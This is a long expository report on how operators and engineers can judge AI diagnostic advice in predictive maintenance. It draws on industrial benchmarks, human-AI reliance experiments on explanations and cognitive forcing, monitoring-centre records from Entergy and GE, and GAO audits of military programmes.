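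Two multiple-choice tests compare models with people. *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses ISO tables to create questions about which sensors reveal which failures. OpenAI's o1 answered 60.4% of 2,667 questions correctly, and three experts averaged 60.2% on a sample of 80. The model's score fell to 44.2% when the researchers reworded and reformatted the questions. With ten options per question, o1 scored below 6%, worse than guessing, but this is weak evidence of its engineering knowledge because the models weren't told that only one option was right, and o1 chose almost four on average.

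On the maintenance-action questions in *DiagnosticIQ*, the best model scored 73.6%, while nine practitioners averaged 45.0%. *DiagnosticIQ* then reversed the conditions in the questions, making the original answer wrong. The best model still chose that answer 63% of the time. It evidently matched the type of question to the usual remedy without using the readings. A model can therefore beat practitioners on the standard test and still give bad advice when a familiar alert has an unfamiliar cause.

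Better models have since replaced the ones that earned these scores. The most recent comparison, by Chen and colleagues, tested a different task. Agents had two hours to build a prediction model for equipment using data from some machines, and the model was then tested on others. Across 24 datasets, GPT-6 Astra's models had on average 43% less error than a simple baseline, followed by Kimi K3's with 40%, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's with 36% and GPT-6 Luna's with 31%. Only 6 of 30 rebuilt versions of published methods beat Astra's own design. But about 9% of Astra's models were worse than the baseline, and an operator could identify those only by testing them on machines that the agent had not seen. Although a plant can now get a custom model in an afternoon, it may have to wait years for enough failures to test it.

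### Checking a written diagnosis

Suppose an agent writes: "Vibration at 76 Hz has doubled since Monday. This indicates a pit in the outer ring. Replace the bearing within two weeks." An engineer can check parts of this immediately. The sensor record shows whether the vibration doubled, and the bearing's geometry shows whether 76 Hz is the outer-ring frequency. The engineer couldn't check a bare figure of 30% this way.

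However, a recommendation can be bad even when the statements given with it are true. The vibration may have doubled because the pump is running at a higher load, and nothing in the message supports the two-week figure. The engineer has to check that the readings are real and that the conclusion follows from them. The reversed questions in *DiagnosticIQ* suggest a practical way to do the second check. The engineer can change the key reading in a copy of the case, for example to normal vibration at 76 Hz, and ask the agent again. If it still recommends a new bearing, its advice didn't depend on that reading.

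A written diagnosis is harder to score over time. Words such as "likely" have no agreed frequency, and a diagnosis can name the right fault and a sensible repair but the wrong cause. Having another language model grade the diagnoses doesn't solve this. In a trial by Li and colleagues, experts rated the benchmark's tasks for realism, difficulty and correctness, and agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With a language model as judge, the figure was 0.61. Operators can avoid much of the problem by requiring the agent to record the machine, the suspected fault, the period and a probability in fixed fields beside its text. Analysts can then score those entries like any other forecast.

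Many plants will add a language model to their existing diagnostic software, and they need to know whether the combination is better than the software alone. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) points out that recent industrial benchmarks mostly test whether a model can solve problems or use tools instead. A plant can test the combination by saving the diagnostic tool's answer before the language model interprets it, then comparing the tool's answer and the model's with what technicians find when they open the machine. The informative cases are those where the two answers differ. If the language model changes more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, the engineer should read the tool's output directly.

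## What experiments show about people checking AI advice

A plant could make the same comparison for its engineers by counting how often they correct a wrong recommendation and how often they replace a right one with a wrong decision. Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, mostly outside maintenance. They give people advice from an AI system, make sure some of it is wrong, and record what people accept. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

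### Counting both kinds of mistake

An overall acceptance rate can't show whether reliance is appropriate. Suppose software is right in 80 of 100 recommendations, and an engineer accepts 80. If those are the 80 right ones, every decision is right. If the engineer picked 80 at random, about 64 would be right and 16 wrong. The engineer would also have rejected four wrong recommendations, which makes 68 right decisions. Researchers therefore use two separate rates:

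over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

under-reliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

The engineer who picks at random has an over-reliance of 80% and an under-reliance of 20%, but looser definitions can miss this problem. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support for industrial tasks, lists three signs of excessive reliance from the literature. This engineer shows none of them: people accept advice more often than the system is right, they accept wrong advice more often than right advice, or they abandon right answers because of wrong advice more often than they abandon wrong answers because of right advice.

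Even the two separate rates don't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, in 20 of which people made a decision before and after seeing the advice. This lets researchers look only at cases where the person's first decision differed from the software's. If an engineer was wrong at first on 20 cases where the software was right, and switched on 12 of them, the engineer's relative AI reliance is 60%. If the engineer was right at first on 10 cases where the software was wrong, and kept the original answer on 7, the relative self-reliance is 70%.

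All these measures need adjusting for maintenance, because experimenters usually count advice as wrong if it doesn't match what turns out to be true. In the 1,000-pump fleet, replacing all 59 bearings was worthwhile even though 50 of the alerts were false. An engineer who approved every replacement would have made no mistake, but would score 100% for over-reliance under the usual measure. For a plant, "right advice" should mean the action that costs least on average, given what anyone could have known at the time.

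One of the two errors comes from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and the other from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier findings that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than people overall. *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0* (2022) notes that maintenance decision-makers often refuse to use system-generated advice. These refusals count as algorithm aversion only if the advice was worth following, and few plants have the records to show whether it was.

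Teaching people about an AI system's weaknesses doesn't reliably help them judge when to rely on it. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether a debugging exercise would improve users' judgment. The results didn't show that it did, and the paper warns that showing people an AI's weaknesses may lead them to reject good advice.

### Checking circuit boards and X-rays

The strongest industrial evidence comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 factory workers to judge 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, within 35 minutes. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and quality scores from 0 to 100, produced by the same AI and identical for all workers. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had flagged as possible defects.

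Workers with the heatmap detected 93.0% of the defects, compared with 82.0% for workers with the score alone. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of defective and faultless boards that workers judged correctly, was 96.3% with the heatmap and 88.6% without it. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score therefore made its results considerably worse, mainly by overruling it when it was right, while workers who also saw the heatmap made them slightly better. The heatmap group rejected 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, and the score-only group rejected 86.4%. But the AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, so this comparison depends on how workers reacted to five images. A few unusually obvious defects could explain much of the workers' success in catching the AI's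 errors.

Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The heatmap again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but this time it didn't help people catch the AI's mistakes. Radiologists with the heatmap overruled 50.8% of the wrong predictions, and those without it overruled 57.7%. The AI was again wrong on about five images, so that difference may be chance. The heatmap clearly made radiologists accept more of the AI's right predictions, 82.1% instead of 72.4%, so they got better results by following a fairly good AI more often.

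An explanation can also persuade people of something false. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 people judged AI predictions about industrial inspection images. The researchers called an explanation misleading if the person found it helpful but reached the wrong verdict on the prediction. This happened in 3.1% of cases for a system that computed its prediction from the same concepts it displayed, and in 11.7% and 18.4% for two systems in which a language model put the result into words. The systems also made different predictions, so differences in accuracy may account for some of the gap. Still, asking engineers which explanations they find more helpful isn't enough for an operator to choose between two diagnostic tools.

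Experiments on maintenance decisions are scarce. Cummins (2026), in *The impacts of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on predictive maintenance Tasks*, had participants fix faults in a simulation and report their confidence and satisfaction after each one. Such ratings can show whether people like a system, but a satisfied participant may have accepted wrong advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* measured how much people intended to rely on a chatbot or a graphical display, but didn't test whether they accepted bad recommendations. Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied the real repair decisions of expert truck technicians before and after their employer introduced a breakdown-prediction tool. Their study is much closer to the engineer's situation, but it wasn't a randomised experiment, so they had to estimate the tool's effect using a model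 of the technicians' decisions.

### Explanations that show how the model decided

Because maintenance software seldom has a picture to highlight, it more often gives feature attributions, which divide a prediction among the model's inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. For example, suppose a model gives a typical pump a 2% chance of failure. For a particular pump, the figure rises to 20% when only its vibration is considered, 6% when only its temperature is considered, and 30% when both are. Vibration therefore adds 18 percentage points if it is considered first and 24 if it is considered second. SHAP averages the two and credits vibration with 21 points. Temperature adds 4 or 10 points, so it gets 7. The two credits add up to the full rise of 28 points. Another common method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour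 in cases close to this one.

An engineer can use these figures to decide what to check. If vibration accounts for most of the prediction, a loose accelerometer would undermine it, while a faulty thermometer would hardly affect it. But attributions describe the model rather than the pump, so they could show that one Salem classifier relied on a motor bearing's temperature without showing whether that pattern was real. To find an error, the engineer has to compare what the model did with what it should have done, and an engineer who already knew what it should have done might not need the model.

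In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting strangers' incomes and identifying professions from short biographies. Participants rejected the AI's prediction for one of three reasons: they already had a strong view of the answer, they thought the AI had given weight to the wrong facts, or they suspected that the AI handled that kind of case badly. Feature attributions increased over-reliance. Example-based explanations, which showed two similar cases from the training data with the AI's predictions and the true answers, reduced it. People with these examples did better than people or the AI alone.

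A randomised experiment, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), found almost the opposite. No style of explanation improved reliance, and styles with examples made people more likely to accept wrong advice, although the examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret. This experiment is better evidence about the average user, because Chen, Liao and colleagues had few participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful. But their result suggests that examples could help in a plant if the software shows an engineer the three most similar past alerts and what technicians found inside those machines. If all three alerts turned out to be false, the engineer has a reason to inspect the machine before replacing anything. Without those outcomes, similar sensor readings show only that the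 model's data already included such readings.

Software may also display the expected consequences of each choice, such as the loss if a pump fails. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) tested this with loan decisions in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They recruited 121 people online, without requiring lending experience, and asked each to approve or reject 12 loan applications, four of which came with a wrong AI recommendation. People accepted 62.0% of the wrong recommendations when they saw no explanation, 62.5% with feature attributions, and 70.9% when they saw the predicted profit or loss. In this small pilot, the increase could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The increase came mostly from cases where the AI predicted a loss, which are similar to a maintenance alert that displays the $100,000 cost of a failure.

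Across the three groups in the loan experiment, people made the right decision 66.1% of the time, slightly less than the 66.7% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. This overall result is more discouraging than the effect of any display. For every 12 loans, people corrected about 1.4 of the AI's errors and introduced about 1.5 of their own.

### The cost of checking

Explanations sometimes reduce over-reliance on AI advice and sometimes increase it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that this happens because people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem unaided, many people will do neither and accept the advice. An explanation helps only if it makes checking much easier.

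In five studies, researchers asked 731 people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted the route. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it would find the mistake. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to over-reliance, meaning how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, because following a coloured line was far easier than searching for the exit. The researchers also varied how hard the explanations were to follow, for example by listing the turns in words, and found that easier explanations reduced over-reliance more. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than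 in small ones. Engineers will probably defer to software most when it is hardest to check, for instance when an alert depends on sound they can't hear.

This account fits the inspection results well. A factory worker could take a few seconds to compare the highlighted part of a circuit board with a picture of a faultless one. A radiologist with a heatmap knew where to look, but still had to do the hard part of the task, deciding whether a faint shadow was a lesion. Feature attributions make checking even harder, because people have to judge whether each weight is reasonable.

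*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern. People who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. The correlations are modest, and people who already distrusted the AI may have turned to the evidence for that reason. But the results suggest that a maintenance display should put the vibration spectrum next to the model's account of its reasoning, with the expected fault frequency marked on the spectrum so that an engineer can check the peak in seconds.

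Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues point out in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) that there is no consensus on which explanations maintenance staff need. Staff may want to locate a fault, judge its severity, choose a repair or find its cause. An attribution that identifies the right sensor may be useless for choosing between two repairs. The effort needed for checking will differ for each of these purposes.

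Engineers may not want to do a check even when it is worthwhile for the operator. If a check takes an hour and changes one decision in 50, an engineer spends an average of 50 hours on each correction. At $100 an hour, the operator gains if the average correction saves more than $5,000. But the engineer has spent 49 of those hours on checks that changed nothing, and has a backlog of other jobs. Operators that want careful reviews need to schedule time for them.

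Paying people for accuracy had mixed effects. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that over-reliance fell as they paid more for correct answers. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of participants and saw no improvement, perhaps because the bonus was small and most people couldn't expect to win it.

### Extra work, uncertainty scores and warnings

Beck and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions, which were presented as an AI's answers from company reports. The researchers had written the answers themselves so that they could control the errors. They made the first three either all correct or all wrong, which did not affect how people treated the rest. They scored people on the other seven, four of which were wrong.

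Half the participants had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected an answer. This extra work made them reject fewer answers, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was slightly higher than that of the other participants (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors. A plant that requires engineers to explain each override would probably see a similar effect. This may help where engineers override too often, but it will also discourage some justified overrides. Asking for a short reason with approvals too would make the effort required for each choice more equal.

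The type of error mattered far more than the extra work. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Engineers know their subject better than these participants knew emissions accounting, but they probably also miss more of the errors that take understanding to find. For example, a wrong pump number in an AI's diagnosis is easier to notice than a diagnosed fault that could not have produced the recorded vibration.

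People who were sceptical of AI did better in this experiment because they accepted fewer wrong answers. But they also rejected more right answers, and four of the seven scored answers were wrong, which favoured distrust. With software that is nearly always right, the same attitude could easily do more harm than good, so this result doesn't mean that operators should choose sceptics as reviewers.

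Experts can still accept wrong AI advice when they are shown how uncertain the AI is. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with the AI's classification and an uncertainty score. Six of the nine classifications were wrong, and the experts agreed with the AI in 12 of their 30 responses to those six. With so few responses, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 60%, and no comparison group worked without the scores. The researchers had chosen the images so that three of the six wrong classifications had low uncertainty. In those cases, an expert who trusted the score was using it as intended but was misled by it.

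The experts then saw which parts of the image made the AI uncertain. This tended to raise their confidence when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong and uncertain. The effect was mixed when the AI was wrong but had a low uncertainty score. In four responses, the expert became more confident in a wrong answer because the AI had marked as uncertain the same things the expert doubted. An engineer could likewise become more confident in a wrong diagnosis if the software marks a sensor as uncertain and the engineer also distrusts it, even though this agreement is no evidence that the diagnosis is right.

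General warnings appear to have even less effect. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates how much a user trusts it and compares this with an estimate of how trustworthy it is. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, while a hidden researcher sometimes introduced flaws into its answers. After 16 of 25 such events, the estimate of the user's trust didn't change. When the estimates indicated that a user trusted the chatbot too much, it displayed a message asking them to verify the output carefully. In 21 of the 26 cases where it gave only this message, the trust estimate stayed the same.

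These numbers are tentative. The trust estimate depends mostly on whether the user accepted each answer, so it may miss growing doubts. The researchers also chose many of the estimate's settings by judgement, and they designed the study to test the system, not to measure the effect of warnings. Still, a permanent notice that "AI can make mistakes" probably doesn't help much, because it gives an engineer no reason to doubt one alert more than another.

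### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing, a more demanding approach, makes people think before they can accept the software's advice. The software might make them wait for the explanation, or record their own judgement before it shows the AI's. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the few methods that improved appropriate reliance, while attributions, examples and displays of uncertainty had no clear effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a drawback seen in the best-known experiment, from 2021, where cognitive forcing made people reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. People in that experiment also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

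Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose cognitive forcing raises the share of wrong recommendations that engineers reject from 40% to 60%, and lowers the share of right ones they accept from 95% to 90%. If 40 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, engineers reject eight more wrong ones and three more right ones. If only 10 are wrong, they reject two more wrong ones and four or five more right ones. Experiments usually include many wrong recommendations, so cognitive forcing looks better in them than it would with more accurate software. The harm from each mistake also matters, because wrongly rejecting one alert about a failing turbine can be worse than dozens of needless inspections.

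For maintenance, recording the engineer's judgement first also gives the operator data to test whether the engineer contributes independent evidence. To limit the extra work, the software could ask for a prior judgement only on a random sample of alerts and on those close to the action threshold. Engineers should base that judgement on the readings and their knowledge of the machine. If an alert depends on signals they can't examine, guessing first may only make them more inclined to defend their guess.

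### From the laboratory to the plant

The experiments differ from maintenance most obviously in who took part and how often the advice was wrong.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | 48 factory workers | Circuit boards | 2.5% |
| Senoner and colleagues | 113 radiologists | Chest X-rays | 10% |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 731 people online | Mazes | About 20% |
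| Jakubik and colleagues | 121 people online | Loans | 33% |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 people online | Emissions figures | 57% of scored answers |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 medical experts | Blood cells | 67% |

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Lay participants can sometimes substitute for experts. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with people recruited online, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. But that task involved comparing two pictures, which anyone can do. Lay participants can't substitute for engineers when the task is to decide whether a vibration pattern fits a gearbox.

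Experimenters include frequent errors because they can measure over-reliance only when advice is wrong. The mix of right and wrong advice is more uneven in a plant. In the 1,000-pump fleet, about 85% of alerts were false, a higher error rate than in any of these experiments, and one likely to make engineers reject alerts too readily. Only about 0.1% of the software's all-clears were wrong. Factory workers could catch defects the AI had missed because they looked at every board, including those it had passed. Maintenance engineers normally review only alerts, so they usually wouldn't see a fault the software had missed.

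Engineers also get different feedback. During training in the maze and loan experiments, participants learned immediately whether they were right, but they got no feedback while the researchers measured their performance. An engineer gets feedback for years, but it comes late and is incomplete, because a repair hides whether the part would have failed. If the engineer rejects an alert and the pump keeps running, they may become more confident in rejecting alerts, even if they were just lucky. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time, and these experiments don't show how a few years of such feedback would affect an engineer's judgement.

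Operators could learn more by testing their own engineers on old alerts where a teardown has shown the machine's true condition. The engineers would judge each case from the information available on the day, then see the software's advice and decide again. Different groups could use different displays. The engineers would know they were being tested and would probably check more carefully than usual, so the results would show what they can do at their best. Detecting a fall in over-reliance from 40% to 25%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, would take about 150 judgements of wrong advice for each display. Ten engineers could provide these from 15 cases each, but answers from the same engineer aren't independent, so a reliable test would need more engineers and more cases. Few plants have that many engineers, so several sites or a vendor's customers would have to run the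 test together.

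## What operating records and surveys show

Power companies and manufacturers run remote monitoring centres that pool alerts from dozens of plants so that a small team of specialists can watch the machines. The centres' records give some idea of what happens to alerts in daily use.

### How a monitoring centre handles an alert

Power Magazine's *Entergy's "big catch"* describes a centre that Entergy, a US power company, opened in Texas in 2002 to monitor 18 of its fossil-fuel plants. Two specialists work each shift, one with a background in plant operations and the other in instruments or predictive maintenance. Most have 20 to 30 years' experience. The software monitors readings for subtle changes and alerts the specialists before the plant's own alarms would sound.

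A specialist compares the readings with calculated values, past trends and similar machines to decide whether the cause is a bad sensor, a change in operation or a real fault. The specialist then searches the maintenance system to see whether the plant already knows about the problem. If it doesn't, the specialist e-mails the shift operators if the problem is minor, or phones the control room if a shutdown, damage or injury may be imminent. The centre checks the input data and whether the diagnosis is plausible, and the plant inspects the machine. EPRI Journal (2018) describes technical experts sorting through alarms in much the same way at Duke Energy's centres in three US states.

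Entergy's best-known case involved the generator at its Waterford 2 unit. A routine review on 12 December 2007 found nothing wrong. At 12:59 p.m. the next day, the software put the vibration of one bearing on a watch list, and 40 minutes later it added a second bearing. The specialist phoned the control room and then a vibration expert, who was on the way to the plant by 3:20. Operators began shutting the unit down at 5:48. Engineers suspected the exciter, which supplies current to the generator's rotor, but they found no problem when they inspected it. They then pulled out the rotor and found a crack halfway round the shaft and at least 1.5 inches deep.

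By 3:20, the highest readings had reached about 5 mils (thousandths of an inch), the plant's alarm limit. The software's warning had therefore come roughly two hours before the plant's alarm. The earlier warning was useful because staff believed the shaft would have broken before the unit's scheduled stop late that night.

Centres need people to screen alerts because a large number of models can produce many false alerts, even if each model is reliable. *Continuous Online Monitoring for Process Anomaly Detection and Predictive Maintenance* (Farber and Agarwal, 2024) describes tools from Idaho National Laboratory that sorted more than 1,500 sensors at a nuclear plant into over 1,000 overlapping groups. Four groups detected a condenser problem, although nobody had told the software what to look for or where. But if each of 1,000 groups gave one false alert a year, the plant would receive nearly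 three a day.

Screening takes a lot of expert time. In *Unsupervised Causal Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Saxena, Goldfarb and Clark tested a detector on ten months of past data from a nuclear plant. It flagged 13 periods, which plant experts then labelled as true, false or late detections. Saxena and colleagues call this validation the key bottleneck, because experts must search the plant's history to learn what was happening at the time. New detectors often flag deliberate power reductions, routine chemical dosing or planned maintenance.

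Labelling alerts can't reveal failures the system missed, so someone also has to start from known failures and check whether the system flagged them. Saxena and colleagues chose their test period because of a known feedwater pump failure. Staff had noticed the problem on a routine tour, when the pump was already close to failing.

### What the published counts include

GE runs a much larger centre in Atlanta. According to GE (2015), more than 50 engineers there analysed over 35,000 alarms a year from more than 1,500 gas turbines and generators. In 2014 they assisted customers 3,087 times and prevented 132 unplanned or forced outages. That is about 23 alarms per machine, one assist for every 11 alarms, and one prevented outage for every 23 assists. (Elsewhere in the same press release, GE puts the number of assists at more than 8,000, which would be about one for every four alarms.)

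These ratios are not false-alert rates, because several alarms may come from one fault, and engineers may close an alarm because it is false, trivial or already known to the site. GE also doesn't report how many outages the centre failed to foresee, so the 132 it prevented may be most of the outages it could have caught or only a small share. For a centre it acquired from Alstom, GE reported more than 300 early warnings and 28 prevented outages in 2016, or about one prevented outage for every 11 warnings. That centre's warnings may have been better, or it may have contacted customers only about serious problems.

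*Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists other claims from industry and the armed forces. The table shows which figures would look worse if the software missed more failures.

| Claim | Who produced it | Do missed failures affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 132 power-plant outages prevented in 2014 | GE | No |
| Trips per 1,000 hours down about 25% since 2009 on two turbine models | GE | Yes |
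| Over 95% of predictive prompts valid | An unnamed airline | No |
| Operational disruptions down 30–50% | An unnamed aviation company | Yes |
| Roadside truck breakdowns down 20% | Trucking industry sources | Yes |
| Railway maintenance costs down 8–10% (possible saving) | GAO, from industry and official data | Yes, through repair costs |
| 29 emergency helicopter landings avoided | US Navy and Marine Corps | No |

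The airline's 95% is far above the 15% precision in the 1,000-pump example. If software for that fleet still detected 90% of failures, it could reach 95% only by giving false alerts on about one sound pump in 2,000 each month, instead of one in 20. This is possible if the fault has an unmistakable signature. An airline could also reach 95% by setting the limit so high that the software alerts only when failure is nearly certain, but the software would then miss more failures. "Valid" might also mean only that the technician found something worth fixing.

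A fall in total breakdowns is better evidence than a count of prevented ones, because the total includes failures that the predictions missed. But a fall can have other causes, such as redesigned parts or lighter use. For example, the US Navy tracks "physiological episodes", in which pilots suffer from a lack of oxygen or a loss of cabin pressure. Across several types of jet, these rose from 13 in 2010 to 165 in 2017. After the Navy introduced predictive maintenance for the problem in 2019, it reported a fall of about 80%. However, episodes might have fallen anyway after such a steep rise, and any other changes the Navy made in those years could also have affected the figure.

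### What auditors found in the US military

The US Department of Defense first told the armed services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that the services were running pilot programmes but did not regularly replace parts because of a forecast. Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (2022) reports that the reasons GAO gave included little buy-in among rank-and-file maintainers, weak oversight and a lack of concrete objectives.

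Sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within a few hours, and an Army commander said the warning may have saved two lives. The Marine Corps reported that maintenance hours on its amphibious assault vehicles fell by 69% over 18 months. But GAO concluded that these successes came from limited experience and that the services generally had no measures for evaluating the results. Army aviation officials told the auditors that they could attest to the benefits but didn't have the data to show cause and effect.

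The Navy was the exception, since it had developed a measure specifically for predictive maintenance. It tracks what share of maintenance is reactive (done after a failure), preventive or predictive. For the F/A-18 fighter, it aimed to cut the reactive share from 40% in 2021 to 20% in 2025 and to raise the predictive share from 21% to 47%. A squadron could reach the reactive target without preventing any failures. If it does 100 jobs, 40 of them after failures, and then adds 100 needless replacements because of false alerts, the reactive share falls from 40% to 20%, although just as many parts have failed and the squadron has done twice as many jobs. The Navy would need to report failures per flight hour alongside the shares.

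### When acceptance stands in for accuracy

Aircraft manufacturers can also judge alerts by whether airlines act on them. Boeing lets its customers decide whether to respond to each alert, tracks their responses, and tunes the alerts to their preferences. In *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice explain how this could work for thousands of alerts. They write that companies often measure alert performance "prematurely or not at all", partly because data on removed parts and logbook entries can be hard to obtain. They propose treating an alert as high-performing if airlines usually accept it and complete the work, and as low-performing if airlines usually reject it or let it expire. Boeing would then calculate precision and the share of failures detected for the lowest-performing alerts only.

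Rating alerts by how often engineers approve them is an easy way to find alerts that nobody uses, and Sindewald and colleagues allow for rejections with other causes, such as a shortage of spares. But this method scores the software by the engineers' judgement, which may be wrong. Suppose 60% of alerts about cracks beneath a bearing's surface are right, but engineers reject most of them because they can't see anything. Another alert, for a cheap valve, is right 10% of the time, but engineers always approve it because replacing the valve is easy. The crack alert would get a low rating, though a detailed evaluation might show that it is worth keeping. Nobody would discover how often the valve alert is wrong, because its rating would be high. The rating also leaves out failures that the software missed.

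Alerts can also go out of date. Boeing developed one for a valve on the 737 MAX that controls cooling air, after the supplier found that the valve usually failed because a seal tore. The supplier later modified the valve to prevent most of these tears, which made the alert obsolete on modified valves. Boeing is switching it off for airlines that have reported the change. An engineer at an airline that made the change without reporting it would be right to question the alert. Sindewald and colleagues warn that if nobody retires such alerts, staff may grow tired of alerts and distrust them. False alerts were still a problem in October 2026, when Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* described maintenance companies adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

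### Work orders that don't record the finding

A work order closed with the words "bearing replaced" shows that somebody acted on the alert, but not whether the bearing was damaged. Analysts will overstate precision if they count every completed job as a correct alert, and understate it if they count only jobs with a written finding. A form with separate fields for the part's condition, the inspection method and the suspected fault would solve much of this problem.

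Even sorting existing records can be difficult. Southwest Airlines' own team couldn't get software to assign standard aircraft-system codes accurately enough, and in 2019 the airline brought in an outside supplier. This example comes from *Restoring Airline Trust In AI For MRO*, an Aviation Week opinion piece that favours the supplier's product.

After an airline acts on an alert, Boeing now also tries to confirm that the condition behind it has gone. Similarly, Farber and Agarwal expect their anomaly scores to rise as a problem develops and fall once technicians have fixed it. A fall after a repair supports the alert. But if a loose sensor had raised the score, and the technician refitted it while replacing a bearing, the score would fall even if the old bearing was sound, so the operator still needs someone to examine the part.

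### When the workshop finds nothing

When a workshop tests a removed part and reports "no fault found", the alert may have been false, or the fault may be too small for the workshop's test, appear only under load or heat, or lie in a different part. At Waterford, the engineers' first inspection found no fault because they were looking at the exciter and the crack was in the shaft. If they had stopped there, the record would have shown a false alert on a generator that was about to break. GAO describes a similar case in which maintenance staff could not find a shorted wire on a B-1 bomber until a contractor located it using predictive analysis.

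How much these results matter depends on the workshop's test. Suppose an airline removes 100 parts after alerts, and the workshop confirms a fault in 60 and finds nothing in the other 40. Assume that the test never reports a fault in a sound part. If it detects a share s of real faults, then

number of parts with real faults = 60 / s.

| Share of real faults the test detects | Parts with real faults | Real faults among the 40 "no fault found" |
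|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 63 | about 3 |
| 80% | 75 | 15 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 |

The precision of the alerts could therefore be anywhere from about 60% to 100%, based on the same workshop reports. Earlier warnings make the problem worse, because the sooner an operator removes a part, the smaller the fault will be and the more likely the test is to miss it. Software that improves by detecting faults earlier could therefore appear less accurate.

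Recording serial numbers lets an operator track the 40 parts after the workshop returns them to service. If many come back with the same alert, while similar parts don't, the original alerts were probably right. For a safety-critical part, the operator may not want to risk returning a faulty one to service, and would need a more sensitive test first.

### How much a prevented failure saved

Nobody can observe the cost of a failure that didn't happen, so every claim of avoided cost includes an assumption about what would have happened. Entergy estimated that repairing the Waterford shaft would cost about $5 million. If the shaft had broken, the clean-up alone would have cost an estimated $20–40 million, not counting injuries. Let q be the chance that the shaft would have broken before anyone else found the crack, L the cost of that failure, and C the cost of the repair. If the repair would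 have cost the same whenever someone found the crack, the expected saving from the alert is

saving = q × (L − C).

| Chance of failure without the alert (q) | Saving if failure costs $20 million | Saving if failure costs $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $15 million | $35 million |
| 40% | $6 million | $14 million |
| 10% | $1.5 million | $3.5 million |

Entergy's staff thought the unit was certain to fail that night if it stayed on line, which would justify the first row if nobody else had intervened. But the readings had reached the plant's alarm limit by mid-afternoon, so operators might have shut the unit down without the centre's call. If there was an 80% chance that the crack would have broken the shaft that night, and a 50% chance that the operators would have kept the unit running, q is 40%. At an assumed $150,000 a year each, the saving would pay the centre's nine monitoring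 specialists for at least 11 years if q is 100%, but perhaps for only one year if q is 10%.

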